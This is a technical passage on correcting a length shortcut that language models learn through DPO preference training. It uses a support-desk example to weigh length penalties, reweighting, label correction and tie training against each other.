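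A length penalty does worse on these 1,000 pairs. In a log-linear policy with length as a feature, it subtracts a fixed amount from the length weight that DPO would reach without it. Here that weight has no upper limit because the longer answer always wins, so any fixed penalty only delays the policy's preference for length. The penalty works better when raters are inconsistent. With error rates of 10% in agreement pairs and 30% in conflict pairs, DPO gives length a weight of 0.67 (again multiplied by β). A penalty of 0.67 per unit of length cancels that weight exactly and leaves the weight on accuracy at 1.52.

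Causal methods instead assume that an outside circumstance may drive both the shortcut and the labels, like the lockdown in the recommendation example from Zhao and colleagues. A standard correction is to compare similar cases, or to reweight the data until the shortcut and the quality are no longer linked. This can correct a misleading mix of pairs, but not a judge who rewards the wrong answer. For the support desk, it could mean counting each of the 200 conflict pairs four times. If their labels are correct, the reweighting gives the policy more evidence that accuracy matters and length doesn't. If all their labels are wrong, it raises the share of wrong labels from 20% to 50%, and length still predicts every label.

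Correcting the labels deals with that fault directly. In this example, a policy that can fit agreement and conflict pairs separately would rank the conflict pairs correctly once trusted raters had corrected 101 of the 200 labels. The raters would first have to find the conflict pairs, and they would need to know which answer is better in each pair they correct.

### Who decides that two answers are equal?

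Tie training needs a similar judgment, since someone has to recognise answers of equal quality. Small errors in that judgment do little harm. Moya and colleagues simulated near-ties in which the quality features had a variance of 0.1 and the shortcuts a variance of 5, and tie training still worked. In the two-feature example, near-ties like these would give weights of 3.66 on accuracy and 0.37 on length, almost the same as the weights from exact ties.

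Large errors can leave the policy worse than before the repair. If the supposed ties actually differ as much in accuracy as in length, and the two differences are unrelated, the weights become 1.15 on accuracy and 0.77 on length. Length then counts about 67% as much as accuracy, compared with 40% before the repair and 9% with exact ties. A rater who can't tell a right delivery date from a wrong one could easily produce ties like these.

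Editing an answer is a safer way to build a tie than asking raters to find two equally good answers, because most of the text stays the same. But changing whether a reply agrees with the user often changes whether it is true. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that building ties at scale is an open problem, and *Selective Tie Learning* lists quality-preserving edits as one of the requirements for natural data.

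Extra length may also be useful in one reply and not in another. The extra paragraphs in a reply about a delivery date are padding, but in a billing dispute they may explain the charge. A single per-token penalty discourages both. Park and colleagues found no significant loss in win rates, but the average could hold steady even if answers got worse on the few prompts that needed a long one.

Ties can be more selective because each one belongs to a specific prompt. The support desk could add length ties only for order tracking and leave the billing dispute data unchanged. It is uncertain whether a language model would limit the change to order tracking, since what it learns about length through DPO also spreads across prompts. The developer would need to test billing replies after the repair, including whether they still explain the charge.
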